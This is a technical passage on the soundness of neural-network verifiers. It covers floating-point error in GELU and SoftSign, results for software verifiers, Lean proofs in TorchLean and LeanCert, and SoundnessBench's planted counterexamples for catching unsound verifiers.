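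Even a perfectly rounded erf does not give an accurate GELU. The usual code computes $\tfrac{x}{2}\bigl(1 + \text{erf}(x/\sqrt2)\bigr)$. At $x = -5$, erf is so close to $-1$ that adding 1 leaves few accurate digits. In 32-bit arithmetic the result is $-1.49 \times 10^{-6}$, while the true value is $-1.43 \times 10^{-6}$. The absolute error is tiny, but a bound that fits the true GELU exactly would be false for the program. At $x = -6$ the program returns zero, although GELU is negative there.

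Rounding can also break the monotonicity that range rules depend on. The study gives the example of SoftSign, $x/(1+|x|)$, which always rises in real arithmetic. Its 32-bit version returns 0.9375 at $x = 15$ but 0.93749994 at $x = 15.0000029$. If an interval contains 15 and ends at the second input, the program's largest output is not at the right endpoint. For the same reason, range rules that assume GELU rises everywhere to the right of its minimum need a small outward margin.

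### Software verifiers on activation code

One answer to these problems is to verify the code instead of the formula. General software verifiers can check C programs using the actual rules of floating-point arithmetic. The study tested eight of these verifiers on 912 small neural network programs, including 57 that check properties of activation functions. It ran every possible 32-bit input and found that 44 of these properties hold and 13 fail.

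Six of the 57 properties concern GELU. Three are linear bounds, one is about monotonicity and two are about how fast the function changes. Another six concern the gated product $x\,\sigma(y)$, which is Swish when both inputs are equal. The study reports that 44 properties hold in total but gives no separate count for GELU. It also assumes that library functions round correctly, so some of its verdicts could differ on a system where they do not.

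The table shows the results on the 57 activation properties, with 15 minutes of processor time for each. A false alarm is a report that a true property fails.

| Tool | Correct | False alarms | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESBMC | 27 | 0 | 30 |
| CBMC | 23 | 33 | 1 |
| Pinaka | 19 | 36 | 2 |
| 2LS | 12 | 0 | 45 |
| PeSCo | 11 | 0 | 46 |
| CPAChecker | 10 | 0 | 47 |
| UAutomizer | 8 | 4 | 45 |
| DIVINE | 4 | 0 | 53 |

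The best tool decided fewer than half of the properties, even though each concerns a single function. None of the tools gave a false proof here, which would have been more dangerous than a false alarm. Many of CBMC's false alarms arose because it treats most library functions as if they could return almost any number, sometimes within a plausible range such as $[-1, 1]$ for cosine.

Giving the tools the source code of MUSL, a mathematical library, reduced false alarms over the whole benchmark from 121 to 25 for CBMC and from 82 to 5 for Pinaka. It also gave the tools more code to analyse, and CBMC's correct answers fell from 371 to 354. On complete networks, the average tool solved fewer than 10% of the problems in every category. None of those networks uses GELU, so the study tested GELU only as a standalone function.

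### What TorchLean proves about GELU

A proof assistant can remove doubts about a verifier's code, but only for the steps that someone has proved. TorchLean's *Verification* separates three kinds of claim. "Proved" means Lean has a theorem, "checked" means Lean has recomputed or validated an imported result, and "assumed" means the step is still taken on trust. The soundness theorems cover a limited set of operations. For example, TorchLean's *Soundness of affine relaxations (CROWN / LiRPA)* contains a complete proof for a small feed-forward network.

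TorchLean uses the faulty rules for GELU that LeanDojo documents as estimates. These rules compute a range and a pair of lines from the tanh formula, with no proof that either is correct.

Similarly, TorchLean's *Supplemental Activation Operators* correctly places SiLU's minimum near $x = -1.28$ but lists no theorem that the computed range is valid. Its sigmoid helper uses a low-order Taylor approximation of exp, which can be very inaccurate away from zero. For instance, the cubic Taylor polynomial around zero gives $-2$ for $e^{-3}$, which is actually about $0.05$. For rigorous bounds, the documentation recommends intervals from Arb, a library that tracks the error in its results.

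TorchLean has gone further on rounding. Its paper, *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, describes an automated method that reads the code of an operation and proves a limit on its rounding error in any IEEE format. A separate theorem limits the rounding error of a transformer block, given bounds on the block's exact intermediate values and its weights. Such results connect a proof about real numbers to the program that runs, but they do not supply the bounds on GELU that the proof needs.

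A different Lean library does have a proved range for GELU. LeanCert's *Transformer Components* builds the range for the tanh formula from interval operations, each with its own proof. It also rounds the constants outwards, placing $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ between 0.797884 and 0.797885. However, the resulting range is imprecise. The documentation describes replacing the tanh with its full range, $[-1, 1]$, which on $[-3, 0]$ gives GELU the range $[-3, 0]$, almost 18 times as wide as the true one. The theorem also needs the margins given earlier before it applies to PyTorch's default GELU.

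### Planting counterexamples to catch unsound verifiers

Most verifiers have no such proofs, so developers have to test them. Testing is hard because nobody knows the right answers to the difficult problems. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported every property in a vision transformer benchmark as proved. No other tool could find a counterexample, and the organisers learned only later that the results were unsound.

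In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) solved this by choosing counterexamples in advance and training networks to misclassify each one by a small margin. They used adversarial training to make the networks robust everywhere else. They then ran strong attacks, including PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, and discarded every planted counterexample in a region where an attack succeeded. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks.

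The benchmark exposed bugs in three established verifiers. On one network with nine hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN reported proofs of all nine false properties when it split neurons and of six when it split inputs. NeuralSAT reported proofs of nine and three, respectively. Both tools use auto_LiRPA, which treated the windows in an average pooling layer as if they never overlapped or left gaps. Its developers fixed the error after receiving the test cases. The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs on a tanh network and two vision transformers, for reasons that remain unknown.

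Tests with known answers have also exposed bugs in software verifiers. The 2022 version of ESBMC reported 234 false properties as safe on the benchmark of 912 programs. The cause was a faulty algorithm unrelated to neural networks, and ESBMC's developers noticed the fault only after an earlier edition of the benchmark appeared. The 2024 version made no such errors.

The original SoundnessBench includes sigmoid and tanh networks as well as the ReLU type used in the competition, but none with GELU, SiLU or Swish. Nothing in the training method depends on the activation, so a GELU version should be possible, though it would be better at finding large errors than small ones. Training aims to make the correct class score about 0.01 below another class at each planted input, so the benchmark would expose a verifier's error only if its output bound is wrong by at least roughly that much. Evaluating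 only the endpoints, which can be wrong by 0.170 at a single neuron, could easily cause such an error, while a tangent point that is wrong in the seventh decimal usually would not.

Checking bounds against sampled runs has the same bias. ACT, a verifier in the 2026 competition, uses such a check to detect unsound bounds. On $[-3, 0]$, the endpoint rule gives GELU a false lower bound that 99.7% of random inputs would expose. A small sample would almost always miss the error in the tangent at $-1.181$ on $[-2, 1]$.

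Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that violated the input limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the input must satisfy its limits exactly, and the organisers compute the output with a fixed version of the software. If the output satisfies the conditions for a counterexample only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that reported it still earns its points, but the result does not count against a tool that claimed a proof. The two GELU formulas can differ by almost five times that tolerance at a single neuron, so a GELU benchmark would also have to specify which formula the network uses.
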